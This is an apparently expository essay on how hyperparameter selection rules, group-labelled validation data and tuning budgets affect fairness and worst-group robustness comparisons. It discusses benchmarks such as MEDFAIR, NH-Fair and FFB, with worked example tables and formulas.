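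Estimated groups can sometimes work almost as well as true ones. In the table compiled by Wang and colleagues, group DRO averages 83.4% with true group labels and 83.1% with groups inferred by XRM. But a researcher who has no true labels can't check how good the estimates are. If the total variation distance between the distributions of a true group and its estimated counterpart is $\rho$ (the largest difference in the probability the two give to any event), a model's accuracy on the two can differ by up to $\rho$. A distance of 0.1 allows a difference of 10 points, which is more than enough for the wrong configuration to score highest.

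### What a labelled validation set costs

The practical argument for using group labels in selection is that a validation set is much smaller than a training set. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs and 19,867 for validation. Not all of the validation photographs would need group labels, because the class labels already exist. To find the 182 blond men, an annotator would need to record the sex of the 3,056 blond people, and a few hundred dark-haired people would be enough to measure the other two groups. Given how much Idrissi and colleagues gained from validation labels, a developer who knows which groups matter should almost certainly pay for them.

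Benchmarks can reasonably allow validation with group labels, but a method tuned this way shouldn't be described as free of group labels. A developer who has these labels can also use the labelled data to fit a model's last layer, so methods that do this belong in the comparison. If a paper claims that its method helps people without group labels, the method's hyperparameters should be selected without them, for example by worst-class accuracy. The paper can also report the score when group labels are used for selection, to show what better selection would achieve.

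Labelling too few examples makes the choice unreliable. The formula for the winner's excess score has a counterpart for how much true accuracy a noisy choice gives up. As before, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the configurations' true accuracies and $s$ is the part of the noise that differs between configurations. Compared with always finding the best of $T$ configurations, the expected loss is

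$$c(T)\left(\tau - \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}\right).$$

The table applies this to 30 configurations with true accuracies around 80%, a $\tau$ of 2 points and an error correlation of 0.75.

| Validation examples in the worst group | Standard error (points) | True accuracy lost (points) | Excess in the winner's validation score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
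| 133 (waterbirds on land, Waterbirds) | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 182 (blond men, CelebA) | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The excess in the validation score does no harm as long as nobody publishes that score as the result. The lost accuracy leaves the developer with a somewhat worse model, but the test score doesn't misrepresent that model. MetaShift, a small benchmark of cats and dogs that Yang and colleagues used, has only 349 validation images in four groups, so its smallest group has at most 87.

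Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land but only 133 validation images, so researchers can estimate accuracy on this group about twice as precisely on the test set as on the validation set they use to choose a model. Moving some of those test images to the validation set would improve their chance of picking the right model but make the final score slightly noisier.

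## Which score should decide between accuracy and the worst-off group?

A researcher with plenty of group-labelled validation data still has to choose which score to maximise. The model with the highest worst-group accuracy often has lower average accuracy, and published selection rules handle this trade-off differently.

### Six models, six rules

The invented models below perform the Waterbirds classification task. Each group has the same number of validation images, so average accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four columns.

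| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 99% | 93% | 72% | 99% | 90.75% |
| 2 | 94% | 98% | 76% | 94% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 92% | 80% | 94% | 90.25% |
| 4 | 88% | 86% | 84% | 88% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 88% | 84% | 91% | 88.25% |
| 6 | 92% | 92% | 80% | 82% | 86.5% |

Selecting by average accuracy gives model 1. Selecting by worst-group accuracy leaves models 4 and 5 tied at 84%.

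**Minimax Pareto selection** breaks that tie. One model dominates another if it is at least as accurate on every group and more accurate on at least one. The rule discards every dominated model and selects the remaining model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Model 5 dominates model 4, so the rule selects model 5. Any model that dominates the one with the highest worst-group accuracy must match that accuracy, so the two rules can disagree only when models tie. Ties are common when groups are small, because accuracy on 20 validation images, for example, moves in steps of 5 points.

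**Distance to the optimum (DTO)** compares each model with an imaginary one that matches the best score any candidate achieved on each group:

$$\text{DTO}(m) = \sqrt{\sum_g \big(A_g^{*} - A_g(m)\big)^2}, \qquad A_g^{*} = \max_{m'} A_g(m').$$

In this formula, $A_g(m)$ is the validation accuracy of model $m$ on group $g$. The imaginary model, called the utopia point, scores 99%, 98%, 84% and 99%. Model 3 is closest to it. Tan and colleagues use this rule to choose the ordinary model they compare fairness methods against.

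**An accuracy floor** limits how much accuracy a researcher may give up for fairness. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, mainly compare methods by plotting accuracy against fairness, but they also report one number: the best fairness score among models that keep at least 95% of the ordinary model's accuracy. Their fairness score is the difference of conditional accuracy (DCA), which takes the largest accuracy gap between groups within each class and averages it over classes:

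$$\text{DCA} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \max_{a,a'} \big|A_{y,a} - A_{y,a'}\big|,$$

where $Y$ is the set of classes, and $a$ and $a'$ are two values of the attribute, here the backgrounds. The floor is 86.2%, which all six models pass, and model 6 has the lowest DCA.

**The Align-Conflict (AC) score** of Lee and colleagues is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One is measured on all the examples that fit the spurious pattern ($A_{\text{align}}$) and the other on all those that break it ($A_{\text{conflict}}$):

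$$\text{AC} = \frac{2\,A_{\text{align}}\,A_{\text{conflict}}}{A_{\text{align}} + A_{\text{conflict}}}.$$

Model 2 wins.

| Model | Worst group | DTO (lower is better) | DCA (lower is better) | AC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 13.0 | 16.5 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 76% | 10.7 | 11.0 | **90.4** |
| 3 | 80% | **9.6** | 8.5 | 90.0 |
| 4 | **84%** | 19.6 | 3.0 | 86.5 |
| 5 | **84%** | 15.7 | 4.5 | 88.2 |
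| 6 | 80% | 19.7 | **1.0** | 86.5 |

### What the rules overlook

The accuracy floor does not prevent a poor choice here. Model 3 is at least as accurate as model 6 on every group, and 12 points more accurate on waterbirds on water. Model 6 ranks first because its accuracy on waterbirds is about equally low on both backgrounds. Without a floor, a model that scored 50% on every group would rank above them all.

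The AC score pools the groups that break the pattern, so Model 2's 98% accuracy on landbirds on water makes up for its 76% on waterbirds on land. The score can still be far better than average accuracy when the validation set is as skewed as the training set. Lee and colleagues used each score for model selection with nine methods and averaged the results. On Waterbirds, when 5% of the training images broke the pattern, selecting by AC score raised test accuracy on such images from 42.8% to 61.1%. On BFFHQ, their dataset of young and old faces, the gain was only 0.2 points when 0.5% of the training images broke the pattern.

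DTO depends on which other models are in the list. Without models 4 and 5, the best score on waterbirds on land would be 80% instead of 84%, and DTO would select model 2 instead of model 3, even though neither model had changed.

Researchers also calculate DTO in several ways. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) measures distance on two axes, accuracy and fairness (one minus the gap between groups), after dividing each by the best value observed. One of its models had an accuracy of 74.5 against a best of 74.9, and a fairness of 81.5 against a best of 92.9. The ratios are 0.995 and 0.877, which put the model 0.123 from the ideal point (1, 1). *Balancing the Scales* (2024) uses the same two axes without dividing. It chooses when to stop training by the distance from perfect accuracy and fairness, and chooses hyperparameters by the distance from the best observed values.

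With DCA as the gap, dividing by the best values selects model 5 in the invented table, as does using perfect scores. Using the best observed values without dividing selects model 6. If a paper reports only that it selected by DTO, readers can't tell whether its rule would pick model 3, 5 or 6.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, show that many of these scores are versions of one formula, the generalised mean:

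$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{n} A_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

This is the average when $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean when $p = -1$, and it approaches the minimum as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. A lower $p$ gives more weight to groups with lower scores. Han and colleagues mention a competition on detecting toxic comments that used $p = -5$. In the invented table, $p = 1$ selects model 1, both $-1$ and $-5$ select model 3, and $-10$ selects model 5.

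### MEDFAIR

In *MEDFAIR*, the largest test of selection rules in this field, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets. The datasets range from fewer than 200 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays, and the others include photographs of skin and of the retina, and CT scans of the heart and lungs. They defined the groups by age, sex, race or skin type, one attribute at a time.

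Zong and colleagues compared 11 training methods. ERM was the baseline, and the alternatives included group resampling, group DRO and several methods that try to remove the sensitive attribute from the network's internal representation. They ran 20 configurations of each method on each combination of dataset and attribute, then averaged results over three random seeds. They scored models by AUROC.

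They first applied three selection rules to ERM alone: best overall performance, DTO with one axis per group, and minimax Pareto selection. The table gives each rule's average rank over 18 dataset-attribute combinations (1 is best, 3 is worst).

| Selection rule | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap between groups | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 2.53 | 2.29 | 1.56 |
| DTO | 1.93 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
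| Minimax Pareto | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.29 |

Minimax Pareto selection gave significantly better worst-group AUC than selection by overall performance. Its overall AUC was not significantly worse, so Zong and colleagues conclude that the improvement need not reduce overall performance much. That is true on average, but the drop in overall AUC was only just short of significance. By the standard formula, two rules had to differ by about 0.78 places in average rank to be significantly different. The Pareto rule ranked 1.04 places higher on worst-group AUC and 0.73 places lower on overall AUC.

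Ranks also don't show the size of the effect. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the Pareto rule raised worst-group AUC by about 1 point and lowered overall AUC by about half a point. On the two large chest X-ray datasets, worst-group AUC changed by less than 0.6 points for every attribute. The big changes were on tiny datasets and included both gains and losses. For age groups in a set of about 300 lung scans, worst-group AUC rose from 57.0 to 65.0, but in a set of 384 retinal scans it fell from 98.3 to 91.4. The lung test set had only about 16 people over 60, so these changes could easily be due to chance.

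The experiment may also understate how much a selection rule can matter. The 20 ERM configurations differed only in learning rate, and training stopped when worst-group AUC on the validation data stopped improving, whichever rule was then used to select the model. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely and found far larger losses when they selected by average accuracy.

Zong and colleagues then used the Pareto rule for all 11 methods. None beat ERM by a statistically significant margin on worst-group AUC, the gap between groups or overall AUC. The same was true when they tested models on data from a different hospital or type of scanner. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and ignores groups, ranked first for both worst-group and overall AUC, but its lead over ERM was not significant.

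This is good evidence that no method in the comparison reliably gives a large improvement on medical images. It is weaker evidence that the methods are useless. With 11 methods and 18 combinations, a method had to rank about 3.6 places above ERM on average to pass the test, so a modest but real improvement could easily have failed.

### When there are many small groups

Worst-group accuracy becomes a poor guide when a dataset has dozens of groups. The minimum of noisy scores is biased downward, and it also varies a lot between validation samples because it depends on the few examples in whichever group did worst.

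Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of 64 groups, with 20 validation images per group. Its measured worst-group accuracy has a mean of about 57% and a standard deviation of about 5 points, whereas its average accuracy has a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. A configuration that is truly 2 points better on every group will therefore usually score higher on average accuracy, but often not on worst-group accuracy.

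*Stylized Meta-Album* proposes a compromise, the average accuracy of the $M$ worst groups, which still leaves out the groups that are doing well. In the example above, averaging the three worst groups reduces the standard deviation to about 3.3 points.

The benchmark lets researchers choose the number of groups. Its images are photographs of birds, dogs, aeroplanes and other subjects, redrawn in 20 visual styles such as clouds or Chinese painting. An experiment with eight subjects and eight styles has 64 groups. In the training data each subject appears mostly in one style, while the validation and test sets are balanced.

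To compare three validation scores for selecting hyperparameters, the researchers trained models by group subsampling and ran a search with each score. They repeated this for ten random choices of subjects and styles. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set with 64 groups.

| Dataset | Selected by average accuracy | Selected by worst group | Selected by three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
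| Aeroplanes | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial images | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

All the models were finally judged by worst-group accuracy. Selecting by accuracy on the three worst groups beat selecting by accuracy on the single worst group on five of the six datasets, and the average gain over all six was 4 points. Only the gains on birds and plants are large compared with their standard errors. Even selecting by average accuracy beat selecting by the single worst group on four datasets.

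Part of the reason is that the search used earlier scores to choose which settings to try next. On hard datasets, the worst group often scored at or near zero whatever the settings, so its scores did little to guide that choice.

The three-worst score did better on three datasets and worse on three when there were 16 groups. With four groups, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, it is close to average accuracy and has no clear advantage, so this result gives no reason to abandon worst-group accuracy on those two datasets.

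### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

Every model in the invented table ranks first under some rule, although model 4 only ties for first. If six research teams had each trained one of these models, each team could publish a comparison in which its own model did best, using a rule that other researchers already use and without selecting a model on test data.

The same freedom exists within a single project, where a researcher can apply several selection rules to the validation data, look at the test score of each chosen model, and report only the rule that gave the best result. This is test-set selection with a short list of candidates, and a reader who sees only the published rule cannot detect it. If five rules pick five equally good models, the highest of their test scores on CelebA's 180 blond men will be about 1.7 points too high on average, assuming a true accuracy of 80%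 and an error correlation of 0.75.

Zong and colleagues checked how 17 fairness papers and benchmarks selected their models and found no common rule. Five papers gave no rule, three reported a range of trade-offs instead of one model, and three selected by worst-group performance on validation data. Others used validation loss, overall AUC or a weighted precision score. One benchmark reported the best test result for each measure separately, so its accuracy and fairness figures could have come from different models. With this much variety, an unusual rule would not look suspicious, though the variety doesn't show that anyone picked a rule because it gave a good result.

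Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, trained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times with the same settings, changing only the order in which it saw the images. For any one diagnosis, overall AUC varied by at most 0.023 between runs, but the difference between men and women in the share of true cases detected varied by as much as 23 percentage points. Part of this variation is noise, because some diagnoses had little more than 50 test cases per sex. Even so, a researcher could justify choosing almost any of the 50 models by its overall performance, and that choice could greatly change the gap between men and women.

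Han and colleagues propose comparing methods without picking one model for each. They vary the setting that trades accuracy for fairness, plot the resulting curve for each method, and compare the areas under the curves. However, someone still has to decide how to measure fairness on the vertical axis.

### Whose losses count

Forde and colleagues discuss an example from a survey in which Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose the fairest of three imaginary models for predicting skin cancer risk.

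| Model | Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| A2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| A3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Worst-group accuracy selects A2, which is 1 point more accurate for women and 7 points less accurate for men than A1. A rule that minimises the gap selects A3, which is worse than A2 for both groups. Although they were asked about fairness, most participants chose A1, which has the largest gap, apparently because they thought accuracy mattered more in medicine.

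Forde and colleagues reply that the answer should depend on the disease. If the task were to detect breast cancer, nearly all the patients would be women, and the model with the extra point for women might miss fewer cancers than A1. Overall accuracy also counts missed cancers and false alarms equally, though false alarms usually do much less harm.

The case for worst-group accuracy follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. An average allows a tiny improvement for a large group to outweigh a serious failure for a small one. Zong and colleagues think the worst-group standard suits diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient need not harm another. For allocating scarce intensive-care beds, they give more weight to the gap between groups, because giving a bed to one patient denies it to another.

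Aiming for equal scores can lead to what philosophers call levelling down, making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Zong and colleagues cite evidence that image classifiers often reach equality this way, sometimes by getting worse for every group. Worst-group accuracy never rewards levelling down, but it has the opposite fault to average accuracy, because a small gain for the worst group outweighs any loss to the others as long as their accuracy stays above the worst group's.

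Moving from model 3 to model 5 in the invented table shows how large that loss can be. If groups were as common in use as in the Waterbirds training set, 10,000 images would include about 117 waterbirds on land. Model 5 would classify about 5 more of these correctly than model 3 but make about 450 more mistakes on the other images. Anyone who selects by worst-group accuracy accepts that exchange, usually without calculating it. It hardly matters for birds, but many people would reject it for patients, though others would accept it if the small group had long received worse care.

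Zong and colleagues found that methods like SWAD can improve results for every group while widening the gap between groups. This makes a model fairer by the worst-group standard but less fair if fairness means equal performance.

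## What makes a comparison with a baseline fair?

Whichever score researchers use to choose a model, they have to use it in the same way for a new method and its baselines. Otherwise, a lead over the baselines may come from cleaner data, extra labels or a longer search rather than the method.

### What has to be equal

A fair comparison uses the same data, split and preprocessing for every method. In *FFB* (the Fair Fairness Benchmark), Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) collected the accuracy that five earlier papers reported on the Adult census data, which ranged from about 68% to 85%. They attribute this range mainly to differences in how each team prepared and split the data, although the papers also tested different methods. A lead of two or three points over a score from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

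A fair comparison also gives each method the same group labels and the same images to train on. If a new method trains on group labels and is compared only with ERM, which doesn't use them, its higher accuracy may show only that the labels are useful. Group balancing is a better baseline because it uses the same labels and did almost as well as group DRO in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues. DFR usually fits its last layer on validation images, so a strict comparison would also train ERM on those images.

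A fair comparison also uses the same selection rule for both methods. The methods tested by Idrissi and colleagues lost 10 to 24 points of worst-group accuracy when hyperparameters were chosen by average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. Choosing the baseline's hyperparameters by average accuracy and a new method's by worst-group accuracy could therefore create a lead of that size between two identical methods.

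Each method should get a comparable tuning budget, and the search should include the hyperparameters that all the methods share, such as the learning rate. Researchers usually develop a new method at a learning rate that suits it. If they then run ERM at the same rate, the baseline uses a value tuned for the new method. The classifiers that Friedler and colleagues left at their default settings are a more extreme case.

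The comparison should also include simple methods that are likely to do well. Every comparison should include ERM and balancing. Comparisons on images should add data augmentation, and comparisons on tabular data should add tree-based models. In large experiments, both data augmentation and tree-based models have matched or beaten methods designed for fairness.

### NH-Fair

Tan and colleagues built the NH-Fair benchmark to test whether fairness methods still beat ERM after a thorough search. They were looking for "fairness without harm", which means making a model fairer without making it worse for any group.

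| Dataset | Images | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 200,000 | Wavy hair or not | Women, men |
| FairFace | 100,000 | Which of seven ethnicities | Women, men |
| Facet | 30,000 | Face visible or not | Women, men |
| UTKFace | 23,000 | Man or woman | White, other |
| Fitz17k | 17,000 | Malignant skin condition or not | Lighter, darker skin |
| Waterbirds | 11,000 | Waterbird or landbird | Land, water background |
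| HAM10000 | 10,000 | Malignant skin lesion or not | Younger, older than 60 |

The benchmark measures accuracy on five datasets and AUC on the two medical ones. Its worst-group scores for Waterbirds cover two groups instead of the usual four.

Tan and colleagues compared ERM with 13 other methods. Five change the training data, for example by resampling it, and eight change the training procedure or adjust a trained model. All started from the same pretrained network, ResNet-18. The researchers tuned each method on each dataset with an automated search of 100 to 200 configurations, guided by validation results. The search covered the learning rate, the weight decay, the choice between two optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights) and the method's own hyperparameters. They averaged the results over five runs. The project took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

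To find which training choices matter most for ERM, they also varied the optimiser, batch size and network depth, and recorded how much five measures of performance and fairness changed on each dataset. The optimiser caused the largest variation in 23 of the 35 combinations of dataset and measure. On HAM10000, the worst group's AUC was 84.7 with the SGD optimiser and 81.7 with Adam. On FairFace, Adam was better, with a worst-group accuracy of 66.3% against 64.6% for SGD. A researcher who used either optimiser for every dataset would have understated ERM's worst-group performance on at least one of them.

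Starting from a pretrained network also raised overall performance, especially on the smaller datasets. Weight decay usually changed the fairness scores by less than half a point. Tan and colleagues therefore advise using most of the tuning budget to choose the optimiser, its learning rate and the pretrained weights.

Waterbirds doesn't fit this advice so well. There, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.5% with a deeper network, ResNet-50, and to 87.0% when the batch size was 128 instead of 256. It also reached 87.1% with Adagrad, an optimiser that the main search did not include. Only two of the 13 other methods did better than that in the main comparison, where ERM scored 84.2%. The other methods might have gained from Adagrad too, but even a baseline with 100 or more tries can be some way short of its best. (These are all test scores, so a researcher who picked Adagrad because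 of them would be selecting on the test set.)

### What NH-Fair found

Tan and colleagues chose the ERM model by DTO (distance to the optimum). For the other methods, they instead compared each candidate model with that ERM model on validation data. They worked down the following list and stopped at the first row that contained a candidate.

| Compared with the chosen ERM model | Candidate selected |
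|---|---|
| Better for both groups | The one with the smallest gap between groups |
| Better for the worse-off group, worse for the other | The one with the smallest gap between groups |
| Worse for both groups | The one closest to the ERM model |

The procedure ignores models that help only the better-off group.

On test data, the selected models did better than ERM for both groups in 29 of 90 combinations of method and dataset. In 9 more they did better only for the worse-off group, and in 39 they did worse for both. The 90 combinations exclude OxonFair on FairFace, because OxonFair can't handle that dataset's seven classes. Tan and colleagues conclude that many fairness methods don't reliably beat a well-tuned ERM. Zong and colleagues found much the same on medical images.

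The exception was RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotation and brightness to the training images and needs no group labels. The paper counts it as better than ERM for both groups on all seven datasets, though the two methods effectively tied for the worse-off group on HAM10000. Its average gain in worst-group score was 0.7 points. The abstract also credits it with consistent "parity gains", but the gap between groups was slightly larger than ERM's on five of the seven datasets.

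Tan and colleagues also tested whether the methods' average ranks differed by a statistically significant amount, but the test had little chance of favouring any method over ERM on worst-group score. With 13 methods (including ERM but not OxonFair) and seven datasets, each counted once, the standard formula requires a difference of about 6.9 places. ERM ranked about sixth on average, so even a method that came first on every dataset would have been only about five places ahead. The counts of wins and losses are therefore better evidence than the significance test.

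The benchmark also includes models that handle both images and text, which the researchers tested without any training on the tasks. Some did far better than ERM on one dataset and worse on another. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, for example, had a worst-group accuracy of 91.3% on Waterbirds but 66.0% on CelebA, where ERM scored 83.8%. These results can help a user choose an existing model, but they aren't a fair test of training methods, because the models were trained on different and much larger datasets.

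### Validation verdicts that failed on test data

A method that looked better than ERM on validation data often did not look better on test data. The table shows the number of datasets on which each of eight methods was better than ERM for both groups.

| Method | Better on validation data | Better on test data |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 7 |
| DFR (last-layer retraining) | 7 | 2 |
| FSCL (makes images of one class look alike to the network across groups) | 6 | 4 |
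| Mixup (blends pairs of training images) | 4 | 3 |
| MCDP (adds a fairness penalty) | 4 | 2 |
| Resampling | 3 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 2 | 1 |
| FIS (adds the training examples that help fairness most) | 2 | 0 |

Some decline is expected, because in a search through 100 or more models, some will beat ERM on the validation data by luck.

DFR's fall from seven to two is probably too steep to be explained by luck in the search alone, since the other methods had similar searches. Tan and colleagues don't explain it, but the most likely reason is that DFR had already been fitted to the validation data. They say they followed the original set-up, which fits the last layer on validation images. If they then scored the model on the same images, its validation score was partly a training score. The verdict on OxonFair, which also uses the validation data to adjust its models, was the same on validation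 and test data for only three datasets.

The verdicts are also very sensitive to small differences. On CelebA, DFR was 0.02 points better than ERM for the worse-off group and almost level for the other, and that was enough to deny it a favourable verdict. Near-ties like this are common because DFR keeps all of the ERM network except the last layer. But they can't explain the verdicts on FairFace, where DFR's worst-group accuracy was 3.9 points below ERM's, or HAM10000, where its worst-group AUC was 2.2 points lower. FairFace has seven classes, so DFR had several times as many weights to fit there as on the other datasets, which again suggests that it overfitted the validation images.

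Researchers could test this explanation by fitting the last layer on half of the validation set and choosing the model on the other half. DFR clearly helped on Waterbirds, which has the kind of spurious correlation it was designed for, so the result doesn't show that DFR is useless.

### Were the two selection rules even-handed?

Every method should have the same selection rule, so it is unfair to use DTO for ERM and another procedure for its rivals. Among the models that beat ERM on both groups, the rivals' procedure picks the one with the smallest gap between the groups' scores. It can therefore reject a model that scores higher on both groups for one whose scores are more equal, which puts the rivals at a disadvantage when readers compare worst-group scores.

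Tan and colleagues reran the selection for three methods with one shared rule, the highest overall score on validation data, so readers can see how much the separate rules mattered.

| | Separate rules | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment's average lead over ERM, worst group | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |
| Datasets on which RandAugment led | 6 | 7 |
| Group DRO's average lead over ERM, worst group | −0.1 points | 0.2 points |
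| Datasets on which group DRO led | 2 | 4 |

Both methods look somewhat better under the shared rule, and group DRO beats ERM about half the time, whereas it mostly lost under the separate rules. The differences are small, and much of the change comes from HAM10000, where scores varied by about two points between runs. So the main finding still holds, but the separate rules slightly favoured ERM.

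The procedure of comparing every candidate with the ERM model is reasonable for a hospital that already has a good ERM model and wants to know whether it can replace that model without harming any patients. Researchers who want to rank methods should instead use the same rule for all of them.

### Tree models on tabular data

Fairness researchers who work with tabular data often compare neural networks only with other neural networks. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* shows why they should also include tree-based models. The study compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, including Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and much larger sets of US census records. Two yes-or-no attributes, usually race and sex, split each dataset into four groups.

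Four of the models combine many decision trees: XGBoost, LightGBM, random forests and an older form of boosting called GBM. They minimise ordinary average loss and make no adjustment for fairness. The methods compared with them included three fairness methods built on GBM and several versions of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) for neural networks, including group DRO.

The researchers trained more than 340,000 configurations. When a method worked on top of another model, they combined every setting of the method with every setting of that model. They also widened the search range whenever one of the best models lay at its edge. Both precautions make the comparison fairer to the fairness methods, which earlier studies had often run on an untuned underlying model.

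The tree models matched or beat the other methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap between groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost had significantly higher overall and worst-group accuracy than the DRO methods. Another method had the highest worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, Adult and Communities and Crime, and neither lead was statistically significant.

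Tree models were also less sensitive to whether they were selected by accuracy or by CVaR, which measures the loss on the worst-predicted share of the examples. Selecting by CVaR instead of accuracy significantly lowered worst-group accuracy for group DRO and another DRO method but made little difference to XGBoost. Overall and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and methods, so selecting by overall accuracy is much safer on these tabular datasets than on CelebA or Waterbirds.

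The study compares the best scores among thousands of configurations. Unless separate validation data was used to pick those configurations, their scores are too high, and the confidence intervals don't account for this bias. XGBoost also had more configurations than the DRO methods. On the largest dataset it had 12,000, while one DRO method had 3,250. But the factor $c(T)$ from the bias formula is about 3.9 for 12,000 configurations and 3.6 for 3,250, so the extra configurations alone can't explain much of the difference in scores. The noise in the scores is also small on datasets with hundreds of thousands of people.

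A more serious limitation is that the DRO methods need a neural network and can't train trees, so the study can't separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the model. It shows only that a neural network with DRO does no better than a tree model without it, not that DRO fails. That finding is more useful to someone choosing a model for tabular data, and any new fairness method for such data should have to beat XGBoost.

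### The same settings or the same search?

In FFB, Han, Chi and colleagues standardised the experiment to end the inconsistency between fairness papers. They used the same preprocessing, data splits and type of network for every method on a given dataset, and they also fixed the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and batch size. They mainly varied each method's control parameter, which sets how much weight fairness gets, and tried 10 to 15 values of it. The benchmark covers methods that reduce bias during training and includes 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets.

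They concluded that HSIC gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness. This method penalises any statistical dependence between a model's predictions and the sensitive attribute.

Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, argue that this uniform setting itself favoured HSIC. They used FFB's code to run seven of its methods on seven tabular datasets. For each dataset they tried seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture, with several seeds and three values of the control parameter. They measured fairness mainly by demographic parity.

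On Adult, HSIC did best under FFB's setting, but under other settings two methods matched or beat it: DiffDP, which penalises the difference in positive predictions between groups, and PRemover, which reduces the information that predictions carry about the group. With a very large batch and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well didn't converge, while two that had looked mediocre gave good fairness scores.

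Ganesh and colleagues have a plausible explanation for HSIC's results. HSIC estimates dependence by comparing pairs of examples within a batch, so it should work better with large batches. Most of FFB's datasets are large, and their batches contain 1,024 to 4,096 examples. On COMPAS and German Credit, where the batch size was 32, HSIC was no longer clearly the best method. This difference wasn't visible in FFB's overall ranking, which combined results from all the datasets.

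When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best trade-offs each method achieved under any setting, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit. The German Credit result is weaker evidence of equality than it looks. The dataset has only 1,000 people and the researchers describe no separate validation set for this step, so noise could make unequal methods look alike. The changes in ranking on Adult are more convincing. Neither study reports worst-group accuracy, but the argument does not depend on the fairness measure.

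FFB is right to standardise the data, the splits and the code. But giving every method the same learning rate isn't fair, because different methods can need different rates. Every method should instead get the same search, including the ranges for shared hyperparameters, the budget and the selection rule. FFB's fixed learning rate is also unclear, since the appendix gives it as 0.001 in the text and 0.01 in the table of settings.

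### Equal trials or equal computing time?

The simplest way to equalise tuning budgets is to give every method the same number of configurations, but this favours methods with few hyperparameters. Suppose a method works well only if each hyperparameter falls in the best fifth of its range. With two hyperparameters, a random configuration has a 4% chance of working well, and 30 random configurations have a 71% chance of including at least one that does. With four hyperparameters, the chance for 30 configurations is only 5%. Real methods usually work well over wider ranges, and some hyperparameters hardly matter, but a complicated method can lose under this rule because none of the configurations tried had good settings.

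If a method loses because it is hard to tune, the result is relevant to its practical value, since users will have the same trouble, but it doesn't show how well the method can perform when tuned well. Good default hyperparameters can also make up for many tuning runs, provided the researchers found them on other datasets.

If every method gets the same computing time, slower methods can try fewer configurations. In NH-Fair, one round of training and evaluation took an average of 58 seconds for ERM and 85 for LAFTR, which trains the network against a second one that tries to detect the sensitive attribute. ERM could therefore try 146 configurations in the time LAFTR needs for 100. The gap is much larger on tabular data. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, the 12,000 XGBoost runs on the largest dataset took one day on an ordinary processor, or about 7 seconds each, while the 3,250 runs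 of one DRO method took 58 days of graphics-processor time, or about 26 minutes each.

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is a reasonable default when the methods take about as long to run and have similar numbers of hyperparameters. Giving each method the same tuning time is better for advising people with a fixed budget. If the two standards could lead to different conclusions, researchers can tune the baseline up to the larger budget and compare the results at both budgets.

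When in doubt, researchers should give the baseline extra hyperparameter tries. With validation selection, extra tries can raise ERM's test score only by finding a better model, so a new method that still wins has passed a harder test. With test-set selection, extra tries would also inflate ERM's score by chance.

### A rival tuned in two ways

Sometimes a baseline's own tuning procedure conflicts with the rule used for the other methods. If the baseline keeps its procedure, the methods are no longer all tuned the same way, but if it doesn't, readers may object that it wasn't run properly.

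Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, solved this by reporting the main baseline twice. Their method, ARL, trains a second model to find the kinds of examples the first often gets wrong, and gives those examples more weight. It uses no group labels. The main baseline was a version of DRO that also needs no group labels and has an extra fairness parameter. They tuned this parameter once as its inventors recommended and once for the highest overall AUC, as they did for all the other methods. The table shows the lowest test AUC of any group. LSAC is a dataset of law students, where the task is to predict who passes the bar exam.

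| Dataset | ERM | DRO, its own procedure | DRO, shared rule | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.7 | 84.3 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| LSAC | 79.0 | 63.8 | 68.3 | 79.8 |
| COMPAS | 67.4 | 57.2 | 61.6 | 65.8 |

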